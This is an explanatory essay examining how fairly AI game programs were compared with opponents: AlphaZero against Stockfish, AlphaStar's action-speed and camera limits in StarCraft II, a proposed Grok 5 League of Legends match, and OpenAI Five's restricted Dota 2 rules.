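If some openings suit one program and some suit the other, no collection is neutral. A forum user named Michel recommended the usual method of engine rating lists, playing many different engines from openings picked at random from a large book. He also argued that people mainly use engines for analysis, so a good engine should play well from any reasonable position. Lai agreed about analysis but said DeepMind had claimed only to have built a program that plays chess well. As a compromise, he suggested starting every game from the normal position and barring each program from repeating an opening sequence it had already played in the match.

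Lai also expected critics to find a weak line in any opening book and accuse DeepMind of choosing it for that reason. He chose the Brainfish book because Stockfish itself had generated it. He doubted the book would matter much with three hours on the clock, since Stockfish finds reasonable opening moves without help when it has time.

Playing from the starting position is the right way to test whether AlphaZero was the better player under the ordinary rules, and AlphaZero clearly passed that test. Testing whether it was better at chess positions in general would require randomly drawn openings. AlphaZero's lead might have been much smaller in such a test, since Laskos found that Leela lost about 100 Elo when he switched from DeepMind's openings to a varied book.

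### Processors without an exchange rate

Hikaru Nakamura doubted the 2017 result because, as he understood it, AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on the equivalent of his laptop. Romstad made a more careful objection in his statement to Doggers, calling the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", between a conventional program on ordinary computers and one on custom hardware that nobody could buy.

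AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 need different kinds of machine. AlphaZero puts every position through a large neural network, which requires an enormous number of simple multiplications that a TPU can do very quickly in parallel. Stockfish 8 scored positions with rules written by programmers, which involve many small decisions and suit an ordinary processor core. AlphaZero would run very slowly on ordinary cores, and a TPU would be almost useless to Stockfish 8. Testers therefore can't compare the machines by timing one program on both, as they would with two laptops.

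In the 2018 matches, Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 60 thousand. As in 2017, this thousandfold difference can't show which machine was more powerful.

AlphaZero's machine was less exotic in price than Nakamura believed. DeepMind compared the speed of one TPU with that of a Titan V, a graphics card on general sale. ChessBase noted that a newer card with nearly the same performance cost $1,200, so four would cost $4,800, which is expensive but far less than a supercomputer. Stockfish ran on two 22-core server chips, not laptop hardware. Prices also depend on the market, and the same card may cost half as much two years later at the same speed.

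Power consumption would be a more consistent way to compare the hardware, since a watt is the same on both machines. DeepMind's summary gave no power figures, and anyone calculating them would have to decide how to count the 44 CPU cores in AlphaZero's machine.

Testers who wanted to match Leela against Stockfish on home computers came up with a conversion of their own. A blog article quoted on a German computer-chess forum, in *Interessanter Blog-Artikel*, defined it as

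Leela ratio = 875 × (Leela's positions per second ÷ Stockfish 9's positions per second).

In the 2017 match, Stockfish examined 875 times as many positions per second as AlphaZero. Tests between Leela and Stockfish can be compared with that match by dividing Leela's speed by Stockfish's and multiplying by 875. A ratio of 1.0 matches the 2017 proportion, and a higher ratio means that Leela has relatively better hardware. In the 2018 match, AlphaZero examined 60 thousand positions per second and Stockfish 60 million, which gives a ratio of about 0.88. The two matches are not quite comparable on this measure, because the 2017 speeds came from the starting position and the 2018 speeds were averages over whole games.

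The Leela ratio can show whether a test resembles the 2017 match, but not whether that match was fair. It also depends on the software, because a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position and so lowers the ratio on the same graphics card, even if it plays better. In a TalkChess discussion, *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"* (2019), one tester called the ratio imperfect but very good and accepted values from 0.7 to 1.3. The user who opened the discussion reported that others considered it a needless restriction that did not make tests more comparable.

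The time-odds matches avoid much of this difficulty. Giving AlphaZero a tenth of the time is roughly the same as giving it a machine a tenth as fast, or less than half of one TPU. One forum user complained in *Alphazero news* that AlphaZero had "vastly faster hardware". For hardware to explain the result, AlphaZero's would need to have been more than ten times better than Stockfish's by some reasonable measure, and by price, at least, the difference was far less than that.

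None of these measures includes training. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games, so the nine hours of training took far more computing than any one person or small company could afford. Romstad had objected to the preprint's "4 hours of learning" on the same grounds. He thought programs like AlphaZero might run on ordinary computers within a few years, but that hobbyists could not create them unless volunteers pooled their machines.

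### The part of the 2017 claim that survived

In chess, the 2018 matches supported the preprint's claim, by Silver and colleagues, of a convincing win over a world-champion program. AlphaZero beat the same version of Stockfish running with its championship settings. It also won when Stockfish had an opening book, when games started from several sets of openings, and when AlphaZero had a tenth of Stockfish's time. However, AlphaZero lost some games in 2018, and its lead was smaller than the 100 Elo reported in the preprint.

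The shogi result held up too. AlphaZero won 91.2 per cent of its games against the version of Elmo that had won the 2017 computer championship. In Go, it won 61 per cent against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program. DeepMind used a version trained for three days, although it also had a stronger one trained for 40 days. Since DeepMind built and chose this opponent, the Go match is weaker support for the claim.

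In 2018 Silver and colleagues went further and called AlphaZero the strongest player in history at each game. In chess, the newest Stockfish they had tested it against was the version of January 2018. By December Stockfish 10 was out, and McGourty, who otherwise found the new matches conclusive, thought it might do better. Nobody outside DeepMind could test this, because DeepMind never released AlphaZero or entered it in a tournament. It published 210 of the chess games, but none from the matches against the January version or against the opponent using the Brainfish opening book. Lai said it was not his decision to release more, and hoped Leela would soon be strong enough for others to run the tests themselves.

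### Later engine championships

Engine championships could then compare the two kinds of program under rules that neither team had written, on machines the organisers chose. In an early Chess.com championship, according to the Leela Chess Zero blog, Leela ran on four Tesla V100 graphics cards, while its 23 opponents had 46 threads each on a 48-core machine. The choice of hardware was still somewhat arbitrary, but no competitor had made it to suit its own program.

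In 2019 Leela and Stockfish met in two consecutive TCEC finals of 100 games each. Stockfish won the first by a single point, and Leela won the second. These finals were better evidence for AlphaZero's method than another match by DeepMind would have been, because outsiders had rebuilt the program and the organisers set the hardware, clock and openings.

The lead ended in the next final, when Stockfish beat AllieStein, another neural-network engine, with 14 wins, five losses and 81 draws, as Sadler reported in *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Leela had gone undefeated in the qualifying division and beaten Stockfish in their games there, but missed the final because qualification depended on results against the whole field. Some of the openings in the final came from AlphaZero's games with Stockfish, including one of AlphaZero's most surprising discoveries, a pawn push in the Grünfeld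 Defence. Stockfish, playing White, won the game in which AllieStein had to defend that line.

In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a type of neural network called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network) while keeping the engine's alpha-beta search. The network is small enough to run quickly on ordinary CPU cores, and because a move changes only a few of its inputs, the engine can adjust its last calculation instead of starting again. The Leela Chess Zero blog described the gains as impressive, "despite initial bugs and ridicule", and reported that almost all the top engines had since adopted such networks. Stockfish has won most of the TCEC finals since then, usually against Leela.

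AlphaZero's developers were therefore right that a program could learn to judge chess positions better than handwritten rules could. Their search method and special chips turned out to be unnecessary, since Stockfish also used learned evaluation while running on ordinary processors. Leela still runs on graphics cards, so whenever it plays Stockfish, the organisers have to decide how many ordinary cores should count as equal to a graphics card.

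## What each side sees and how fast it acts: AlphaStar

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, won ten games in a row against two professionals. Most of the dispute that followed was about how it saw the map and how fast it could give orders. Both matter in a real-time video game, but AlphaZero's critics had no reason to raise them because chess programs take turns and receive every position in full.

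In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players see only the areas near their own units and must scout to find out what the other side is doing. Both players act at the same time instead of taking turns. Players call running the economy "macro" and handling individual units in a fight "micro".

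Good micro can win a fight between equal armies. Suppose each side has four identical soldiers, and each soldier lands one hit a second and dies after taking four. The first player orders all four to fire at the same enemy, so one enemy dies every second. The second player's soldiers spread their fire evenly. They land four hits in the first second, then three, two and one as their numbers fall, and those ten hits kill nobody. The first player wins without a loss by giving one well-aimed order a second. Pulling each wounded soldier back just before it dies also saves soldiers, but takes a separate order for each one at the right instant. With dozens of units on each side, nobody has time to give every useful order.

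### Ten wins and one loss

DeepMind held the ten games in December 2018 and showed them on 24 January 2019. AlphaStar first beat TLO, who played Protoss instead of his usual Zerg, 5–0. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, also 5–0. MaNa was the harder opponent because he specialised in Protoss and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

DeepMind said the games took place under "professional match conditions". All ten were Protoss against Protoss on one map, Catalyst. DeepMind trained hundreds of versions of AlphaStar in a league and used a different one for each game, so what a player learned about one opponent was of limited use against the next.

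AlphaStar's raw interface gave it a list of every visible unit on the map and let it send commands that specified units and coordinates. It could not see through the fog of war, which hides areas where a player has no units. A human player sees only one screen of the map at a time, plus a small overview map.

On the day of the broadcast, MaNa played one more game live, against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map, and he won. He found a way to harass AlphaStar that it kept mishandling, and its larger plans failed while it tried to respond.

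### What the average hid

Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind published a chart of APM in the ten games, with averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface".

The human APM figures included many commands that did nothing useful. TLO used rapid-fire hotkeys, which repeat a command while the player holds down the key, and a key binding that moves units between groups and adds to the count. DeepMind explained this in a note on 29 January, five days after the broadcast. It added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM, which excludes repeated, useless clicks, were sometimes higher than those of both players, but it did not change its conclusion.

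A low average can also hide a fast burst. Suppose a player gives two commands a second for 55 seconds, then 50 commands in a five-second battle. That makes 160 commands in the minute, or 160 APM, far below MaNa's average, but the rate during the battle is 600 APM. If all 50 commands come in the battle's first three seconds, the rate over those seconds is 1,000 APM, and the average for the minute is still 160.

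DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's speed, but the cap allowed bursts like these. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, said after the broadcast that the limits were 600 APM over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 and 300 over a full minute. The first limit allowed 50 actions in five seconds, and AlphaStar did not have to space them out. It could use all 50 in three seconds, a rate of 1,000 APM. The cap alone would even have allowed all 50 in one second, a rate of 3,000, but the game advances about 22 steps a second, so if AlphaStar gave at most one command per step, it could reach only about 1,300.

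During battles, viewers saw AlphaStar's on-screen count of actions per minute go above 1,000. Vinyals pointed out that the game counts some commands more than once, so its figure can be higher than the one DeepMind capped.

DeepMind based AlphaStar's limits on statistics from human players, but people often reach their highest action counts in quiet moments, by holding down keys or switching back and forth between groups of units. AlphaStar could save the same allowance for a battle.

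### Speed in battle

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, tried to measure this for AI Impacts, a group that studies progress in AI. He began with the second game against MaNa. AlphaStar had a lower average APM than MaNa, 180 against 270, and a lower five-second peak, 495 against 615. (These averages are lower than DeepMind's partly because they cover one game, and perhaps also because programs that read game recordings count commands differently.)

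MaNa reached his peak speed early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either any orders. He may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak speed in the battle that probably decided the game, while steering units around dangerous spots, concentrating fire on the most vulnerable enemies and using a special ability to lift others off the ground.

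Korzekwa then looked at about ten bursts in each of the five MaNa games and 15 games between professionals, choosing players whom StarCraft fans considered exceptionally fast. Outside battle, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM over five seconds. In battle, their peaks were usually between 200 and 350. Some peaks were higher, but those bursts tended to include repeated clicks or orders to build new units. Korzekwa could not confidently say that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on battle commands alone.

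AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute (APM) in 14 five-second stretches of battle, and more than 500 in six of them. Its lowest peak in a win against MaNa was just under 500. One professional had won a game with a battle peak of only 215, so winning at the top level doesn't require anything like AlphaStar's speed.

These figures probably understate the difference, because AlphaStar's commands were also perfectly accurate. To pull one damaged unit out of a crowd, a person has to find it, move the mouse and click on a small moving target, whereas AlphaStar selected the unit directly. Its handling of Stalkers, ground units that can teleport a short distance, struck spectators most. It controlled several groups of them around MaNa's army at once, withdrawing damaged ones individually, and commentators thought no human player could do the same.

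Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed gave it a large enough advantage to substantially influence the match, and was probably why it won. But he thought this was harder to prove than many critics supposed. He was not an expert player and had to judge by eye which moments counted as battle. His software sometimes got the timing of events wrong by a few seconds, a large error in a five-second measurement. He might also have missed faster human players.

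The recordings can show that AlphaStar was faster in battle than MaNa, but even a better count of actions would not show how it would have played under a stricter limit. AlphaStar learned its strategies while playing at this speed, so it may have chosen ones that reward fast, precise control. A slower version might have lost with the same strategies but won with others.

### What the camera cost

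DeepMind offered two reasons to think that the raw interface had not mattered much. First, AlphaStar switched its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the professionals. Second, the new version with a camera was almost as strong as a comparable one without. Both scored above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard in match-making rating (MMR), StarCraft's version of Elo.

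The first reason doesn't account for camera movement. A person has to use a command to move the camera and then can't see the place they just left. Vinyals said that a game took AlphaStar about 1,000 moves without a camera and two to three times as many with one, and that DeepMind had dropped the camera mostly to save computing. AlphaStar therefore avoided a lot of work that its opponents had to do, and could fight in several places without losing sight of any.

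Versions of AlphaStar earned their league ratings by playing each other, so a version could have a high rating and still be unable to counter a human tactic that no other version used. MaNa's win in the live game suggests that this happened.

But the loss doesn't prove that the camera was decisive. Korzekwa considered three explanations. The camera may have made the game too complicated for AlphaStar, since this version seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. This version may also have needed more training. DeepMind had trained it for only seven days, as long as the versions that beat TLO, which had lost 94 per cent of their games against the versions that beat MaNa. Or AlphaStar may always have had weaknesses that a good player would find after a few games. Korzekwa thought the first two were the main causes but could not rule out the third.

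DeepMind later measured more directly how much a camera weakened the program, using versions that had only learned to imitate human games. Against the game's built-in "elite" bot, the version without a camera won 96 per cent of its games and the version with one won 87 per cent. By the usual Elo formula, these scores put the two versions about 550 and 330 points ahead of the bot, so the camera lowered the program's rating by about 220 points. The fully trained program may have lost less strength, since it had time to learn to use the camera well.

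### The version in *Nature*

Those measurements come from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2019). The paper describes a new AlphaStar that could play all three races and played under tighter conditions. The team had consulted professional players and employees of Blizzard, the game's publisher, about what those conditions should be.

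The new AlphaStar had to move a camera, and it could see full details of enemy units and place buildings only within the camera's view. Its new speed limit was 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. That is 264 a minute, down from the old limit of 300, but the reduction is much larger over short periods.

| Any period of | Limit in the December 2018 matches | Limit in the *Nature* version |
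|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 actions (600 a minute) | 22 actions (264 a minute) |
| 15 seconds | 100 actions (400 a minute) | 66 actions (264 a minute) |
| 30 seconds | 160 actions (320 a minute) | 132 actions (264 a minute) |
| 60 seconds | 300 actions (300 a minute) | 264 actions (264 a minute) |

AlphaStar could no longer save up actions during a quiet minute and use them in a battle. In theory, it could still take all 22 of its allowed actions within about a second, but then it could not act for the next four.

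AlphaStar was limited to 264 actions a minute, but one action could specify a command, the units that should carry it out and a target, which may take a person several key presses and clicks. The game's own count of effective actions could therefore exceed 264. By that count, AlphaStar averaged between 183 and 211 a minute, depending on its race, with highest peaks between 571 and 823. Its human opponents averaged slightly less, between 165 and 205, but their highest peaks ran from 873 to 4,166. The top figure is about 70 a second, faster than anyone can click, so even this count evidently includes some held-down keys.

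Vinyals and colleagues also reported two sources of delay. AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act on it. It also decided in advance when to look at the game next, waiting 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes several seconds. It would respond about 300 milliseconds after something that happened halfway through an average wait, but could take much longer to respond to an unexpected attack during a long wait.

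### Unannounced games on the public ladder

DeepMind tested this version on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which matches players of similar strength and ranks them on a ladder. In July 2019 the two companies announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder against people who agreed to take part, which most did. It used anonymous accounts, so its opponents did not know when they were facing it, and DeepMind gave it no information about who they were. This removed some of the problems of an exhibition match, because opponents had no special reason to be nervous and Blizzard's system chose both the opponents and the maps.

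The final version played 30 games with each race and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three. Grandmaster is limited to 200 players per region. On average, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

Vinyals and colleagues also published the formula linking ratings to the chance of winning and used it to rate TLO at 6,334 from his 200 most recent games. The last two columns below apply their figures to the size of the server and to a game against TLO.

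| AlphaStar's race | Games won | Rating | Ranked players above it, roughly | Expected chance of beating TLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 60 | 46 per cent |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 130 | 31 per cent |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 220 | 19 per cent |

Thirty games is a small sample, so each rating could easily be wrong by 250 points or more. The Protoss version may have been better than TLO. But the ratings do not support the claim that AlphaStar could beat the best professionals, and Vinyals and colleagues did not make it. They claimed Grandmaster level, which the ladder games support well.

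Some players recognised AlphaStar anyway. DeepMind had to stop an earlier round of testing because, after 50 games, players had worked out which account was AlphaStar's. Korzekwa described how Lowko, a Dutch player who streams his games, beat an odd opponent and then watched the recording. The opponent had never used control groups, the hotkeys that let a player select a set of units instantly. Strong human players nearly always use them, so Lowko realised that the opponent was probably AlphaStar.

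Other recordings showed AlphaStar trapping its own units behind its buildings, crowding an army into a narrow passage and persisting with a plan that was failing. A person who knew about these habits and played it repeatedly might have done much better than the ladder results suggest. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that their test did not measure how well AlphaStar would perform under repeated play.

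### Advantages that remained

The *Nature* version still received a list of units and their properties instead of looking at a screen, so it never had to recognise a unit in a crowded picture or notice a small change in a corner of the display. It also acted without a mouse or keyboard and could select any set of units directly. People can do this less flexibly with control groups.

AlphaStar chose targets on a 256 by 256 grid covering the map, with the same precision inside and outside the camera's view. People can aim more precisely than this on screen, but less precisely when they have to click on the small overview map.

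TLO thought these differences were acceptable. He wrote that the new version felt very different from the one in the show matches, that its control was precise but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve, and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places. His judgement is useful because he had played both versions, but he was not independent, since he had by then joined the project and was a co-author of the paper.

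The evidence from 2019 supports the January claim that a program had learned to play the full game at a very high level, and this held up under fairer conditions. It does not support the explanation that the program beat TLO and MaNa through better decisions, since the version with tighter limits probably ranked below TLO. That drop doesn't show how much speed mattered, because DeepMind had also added the camera, new races and new maps, and the ladder opponents were playing in an ordinary setting instead of a filmed match.

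### Whether a fast program should have to slow down

Korzekwa argued that speed was the less interesting part of AlphaStar's success, because people already know that computers can act quickly and keep track of many things at once. People learn something new from a match if the computer makes better decisions. Vinyals and colleagues added that StarCraft's designers built the game for people with limited hands and reflexes, so removing those limits turns it into a different game.

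The speed cap may also have helped AlphaStar learn. Vinyals and colleagues trained versions under different speed limits and compared their Elo ratings in tests against other programs. With the normal limit, the rating was 1,540. Halving the limit made almost no difference (1,536), but cutting it to a tenth lowered the rating to 1,145. Doubling the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. The researchers suggested that the faster versions spent their training refining how they handled units and learned fewer strategies.

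The experiment suggests that DeepMind gave up little by adopting a moderate speed limit. But these versions had short training runs on one map and played only other programs, so extra speed might still help against people.

On the other hand, speed is a real ability. Human players practise for years to acquire it, and fans see it as part of a professional's skill. People who want a program to do a job would not normally limit it to a person's pace. Vinyals and colleagues hoped that their methods would be useful for self-driving cars, which are better if they can brake sooner than a human driver.

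Some earlier StarCraft bots gave tens of thousands of commands a minute, but none had beaten a professional, so even in December 2018 AlphaStar must have been doing something they could not. It had to build a sound economy and choose a workable army before its fast control could help it win.

Both views are reasonable because they concern different claims. A program's speed should count towards a claim that it can win at StarCraft, provided that the report states the speed openly. To support a claim that the program plans better than people, organisers need to remove its speed advantage, and a cap on average APM doesn't do that. The January announcement claimed better planning, but its evidence mainly supported the claim that AlphaStar could win.

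### Grok 5 and T1

Elon Musk proposed a match with stricter conditions on 25 November 2025. He wanted Grok 5, a model his company xAI was developing, to play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. In that game, two teams of five players, each controlling one character, fight to destroy each other's base. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), Grok would see the game only through a camera, as a person with normal eyesight would, and its reaction time and click rate would stay within average human limits. It would have to learn the game by reading about it and experimenting.

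T1, the South Korean team that had won the 2025 world championship, replied that it was ready. Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, wrote "Let's Discuss" (Sheep Esports, 2025), but nobody set a date.

A camera would remove the advantage that AlphaStar kept even in its later version, because Grok would have to identify everything from an image. The speed limits were less clear. Musk did not say over what period organisers would measure the click rate, so a burst like AlphaStar's might still be possible, and he did not mention click accuracy. Limiting Grok to average human speed might also handicap it heavily against T1, whose players are much faster than average.

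The match does not appear to have taken place. Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December 2026, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), and in November Musk had suggested it might need another two or three months. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that the earlier Grok 4.8 had only just entered reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, at that point.

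Musk's companies have shown a program playing a different game from screen images. Imperatrice (2026), in *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*, described a three-hour live stream on 1 December in which Groktimus played the action game Diablo IV with keyboard and mouse commands. It played alongside three people against the game's own monsters, according to 量子位's *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (2026), so there was no human opponent to compare it with.

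T1 is no longer the obvious opponent for Grok. 정 (2026) reported in *젠지와 BLG, 15일 오전 4시 월즈 결승 격돌…이기는 팀이 창단 첫 우승* that Gen.G, another South Korean team, would play China's Bilibili Gaming in the 2026 world final.

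## Which version of the game is played: OpenAI Five

Unlike AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II under its ordinary rules, OpenAI's Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, played a modified game. OpenAI began with a much simplified version and restored parts of the game between June 2018 and April 2019, so results from different months come from different versions of the game.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and the teams take turns choosing heroes before the game in a stage called the draft. Streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps walk towards each base. Players earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and they spend the gold on items that make their heroes stronger. Each team sees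 only the area near its own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

OpenAI also restricted a few other parts of the game. A courier is a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. A team normally shares one, and the enemy can kill it. Wards are markers that let a team watch a distant part of the map. Roshan is a monster that usually takes a whole team to kill, and it drops an item that brings its carrier back to life. Some heroes and items create illusions (copies of a hero) or summon creatures, so one player controls several units at once.

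### Ten months of changing rules

The table combines OpenAI's announcements with the list of matches and program changes in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

| Condition | June 2018 | Benchmark match, 5 August 2018 | The International, 22–23 August 2018 | Finals, 13 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The same fixed five for both teams | Pool of 18, with a draft | Line-ups set by a third party | Pool of 17, with a draft |
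| Couriers | Five per team, invulnerable | Five per team, invulnerable | One per team, vulnerable | One per team, vulnerable |
| Wards and Roshan | Neither | Both | Both | Both |
| Summons and illusions | None | None | None | None |
| Other banned items | Six, plus items for invisibility | Bottle and Divine Rapier | Bottle and Divine Rapier | None listed |
| Average reaction time | 80 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds | No change announced | 217 milliseconds |
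| Result | Won all four games at an OpenAI event | Won two games, lost one | Lost both games | Beat OG 2–0 |

The June opponents were OpenAI employees and audience members. OpenAI reported that the program also won two of its first three practice games against an amateur team in the 93rd percentile of players, and two of three against a semi-professional team in the 99th.

Players objected that the June version left out the most important parts of Dota 2. Inverse, an online magazine, compared it to tee-ball, the children's form of baseball, because it lacked wards, which professionals use constantly, and Roshan, which they fight over whenever they can. OpenAI added both within weeks and noted that many commenters had expected this to take another year. By the end of August, the main restrictions left were the small hero pool and the ban on summons and illusions.

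### Five couriers, then one

The courier rule changed between two public events 17 days apart, so the change looks like a natural experiment, a comparison created by circumstances rather than by design.

Each team had five invulnerable couriers, one per hero, to deliver healing items. A badly hurt hero normally has to leave the fight to recover, but OpenAI Five's heroes could keep attacking the enemy base. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the program's high-pressure style to this rule. In the Benchmark match, OpenAI Five won the first two games in under 25 minutes each.

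At The International, Dota 2's annual world championship, each team had one courier that could die. OpenAI had trained OpenAI Five with one courier for only six days. It lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming in about 52 minutes, and the next day to a group of Chinese star players in about 45.

On this evidence alone, a critic could reasonably conclude that the couriers had been winning the games. OpenAI did not believe that the new rule caused the losses, although it had expected the change to weaken the program for a while. Several other conditions had changed as well:

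- The opponents were much stronger. Four of the five Benchmark players had played professionally, but paiN was one of the top 18 teams in the world, and the Chinese players had won about $1 million each in tournaments.
- A third party supplied the line-ups, so the program could no longer choose its own heroes.
- On 17 August, OpenAI moved the program to a new version of Dota 2 with new items and abilities.
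- On 18 August, according to Berner and colleagues, the team removed what they call "cheating" observations. They do not say what these were, but elsewhere they use the word for information that a human player could not see.
- In the last few days the team hurriedly changed the learning rate, a setting that controls how much the program changes with each training step, in the hope of a late improvement.

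On 9 August, four days after the Benchmark, OpenAI Five played three private matches against Team Secret, a leading professional team. The matches used the same version of the game as the Benchmark, still with multiple couriers, and the sides drafted their heroes. The program won the first match in 17 minutes and lost the other two. Stronger opponents were therefore enough to beat it even with the favourable courier rule.

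The choice of heroes could also decide a game. OpenAI reported that the program's estimated chance of winning was 2.9 per cent before the third Benchmark game, which it lost with a line-up chosen by the audience. The estimates for the first two games were 95 and 76 per cent. The opponents and the couriers were the same in all three games.

The program's style of play was also a weakness. Berner and colleagues write that early versions favored large group fights. If these went well, the program won quickly, but if it fell behind, it could not recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Both losses at The International fit that description.

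The cause of the August losses remains uncertain, because OpenAI did not have the same people play the program under both courier rules. From October 2018, OpenAI Five won ten games with one courier against professional teams, three against Team Lithium, four against SG Esports and three against Alliance. The broader suspicion that it could win only with five couriers was therefore wrong. Three of the ten games used the line-ups from The International.

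### The match with OG and the public Arena

OpenAI Five beat OG, the winners of The International 2018, on 13 April 2019, winning the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG opened with an unorthodox line-up meant to exploit the program's supposed trouble with early ambushes and unpredictable play.

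OG held the world title but was probably not the best team in the world that April. Machine learning blogger Alex Irpan found it in 11th place in the Elo-like GosuGamers ranking. He thought this hardly mattered, since OpenAI Five had also beaten other professional teams and more training would probably let it beat the rest.

His argument is persuasive for the restricted game. Counting the private matches, the program had won 12 games in a row against four professional teams, which is better evidence than two games against OG. But Berner and colleagues list no rematch with Team Secret, the strongest team known to have beaten it. OpenAI credited the improvement since August to eight times as much training compute. It also reported that the April program beat the August one in 99.9 per cent of games, but they played on the newer version of Dota 2, which favoured the April program because it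 had trained on that version.

After the match, OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, said that OG would certainly win at least one of five further games, and would win "very very reliably" if it could play fifty. OG never got the fifty games, but the public got a similar chance from 18 to 21 April, when OpenAI let anyone play the program online in what it called the Arena.

In the Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games. Berner and colleagues counted abandoned games as wins for the program, and its 7,215 wins included 3,140 of these. Some people left right after a draft they disliked, before the game had properly started. Counting only games that people played to the end, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. The correction is small because most of the people who gave up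 were presumably losing.

A win rate against volunteers depends on who volunteers, so 99 per cent is weak evidence of how professionals would have done. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported that the first human win came after 459 games. The 115 people who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, above the 5,500 that OpenAI had placed in the 99th percentile the year before.

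Canaan and colleagues noted that one team won ten games in a row. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a team that found a working plan could reuse it against the same program. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. His statement is consistent with the winning streak, since ten straight wins show that a weakness existed, and the very small number of other winners suggests that few people could use it.

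### "Superhuman" with 17 heroes

Berner and colleagues conclude that OpenAI Five showed "superhuman performance on a difficult task". They note that the program could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes and that the rules excluded items that let a player control several units. OpenAI had dropped an 18th hero, Lich, after an update changed his abilities. Human-written scripts decided which items each hero bought, the order in which it improved its abilities, and how the courier moved.

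The reduction in heroes looks enormous when expressed as a number of line-ups. With 17 heroes, the first team can have any of 6,188 sets of five. The second team then picks five of the remaining 12, which it can do in 792 ways. The number of possible pairings is

6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896.

With 117 heroes, there are about 168 million possible sets of five for the first team and 134 million for the second, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ pairings, more than four billion times as many as with 17 heroes.

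The number of things to learn grows roughly with the number of heroes and the ways in which pairs or small groups of them interact. This is far slower than the growth in possible pairings of line-ups, so the full game is not four billion times harder. Players do not learn each pairing separately, and even professionals have seen only a tiny fraction of them. A player who has learned what Sniper can do uses that knowledge in every game that includes Sniper, and skills such as judging when to retreat carry over from hero to hero.

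OpenAI's experiments give mixed support for this. In one, Berner and colleagues trained small versions of the program from scratch with hero pools of different sizes. Eighty heroes allow about 85 million times as many team match-ups as 17 do, but early training with 80 ran at about 0.8 times the speed of training with 17. From this they guessed that a full training run with the larger pool would take about 20 per cent longer. The experiment covered only the early stage of learning, and its test games used just five heroes, so it measured how much the extra heroes slowed the program's learning of those five, not how well it played the rest.

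In the other attempt, OpenAI spent several weeks after The International training the main program with up to 25 heroes. The program reached a rating of about 5,000 with the new heroes, roughly the 95th percentile, but was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI had not found out why. It suggested that the network might be too small, that OpenAI's method of choosing practice opponents might not suit a larger pool of heroes, or that new heroes might need more time to catch up with old ones.

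The second result deserves more weight because it involved a strong program that played the added heroes. But it may exaggerate the difficulty, because those heroes entered a training run that had already spent months on the others, and OpenAI later found that starting afresh worked much better. In May and June 2019, it trained a new copy from scratch under the final rules, with about a fifth of the computing used for the original. The copy won over 98 per cent of its games against the version that had beaten OG. A fresh run with 50 or 100 heroes might also have reached professional level, but OpenAI reported no such run and had already retired OpenAI Five from competition.

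The number of possible pairings of teams matters for the draft. OpenAI Five was not trained separately to choose heroes. Its network could estimate the chance of winning from the first moments of a game, so OpenAI computed that estimate for every pairing in advance and searched for the pick that left the opponents' best reply as weak as possible. At a million pairings a second, a computer would need about five seconds for the 4.9 million pairings in the limited hero pool and about 700 years for the 2.2 × 10¹⁶ in the full pool. As Irpan pointed out, the full pool would have required a different method.

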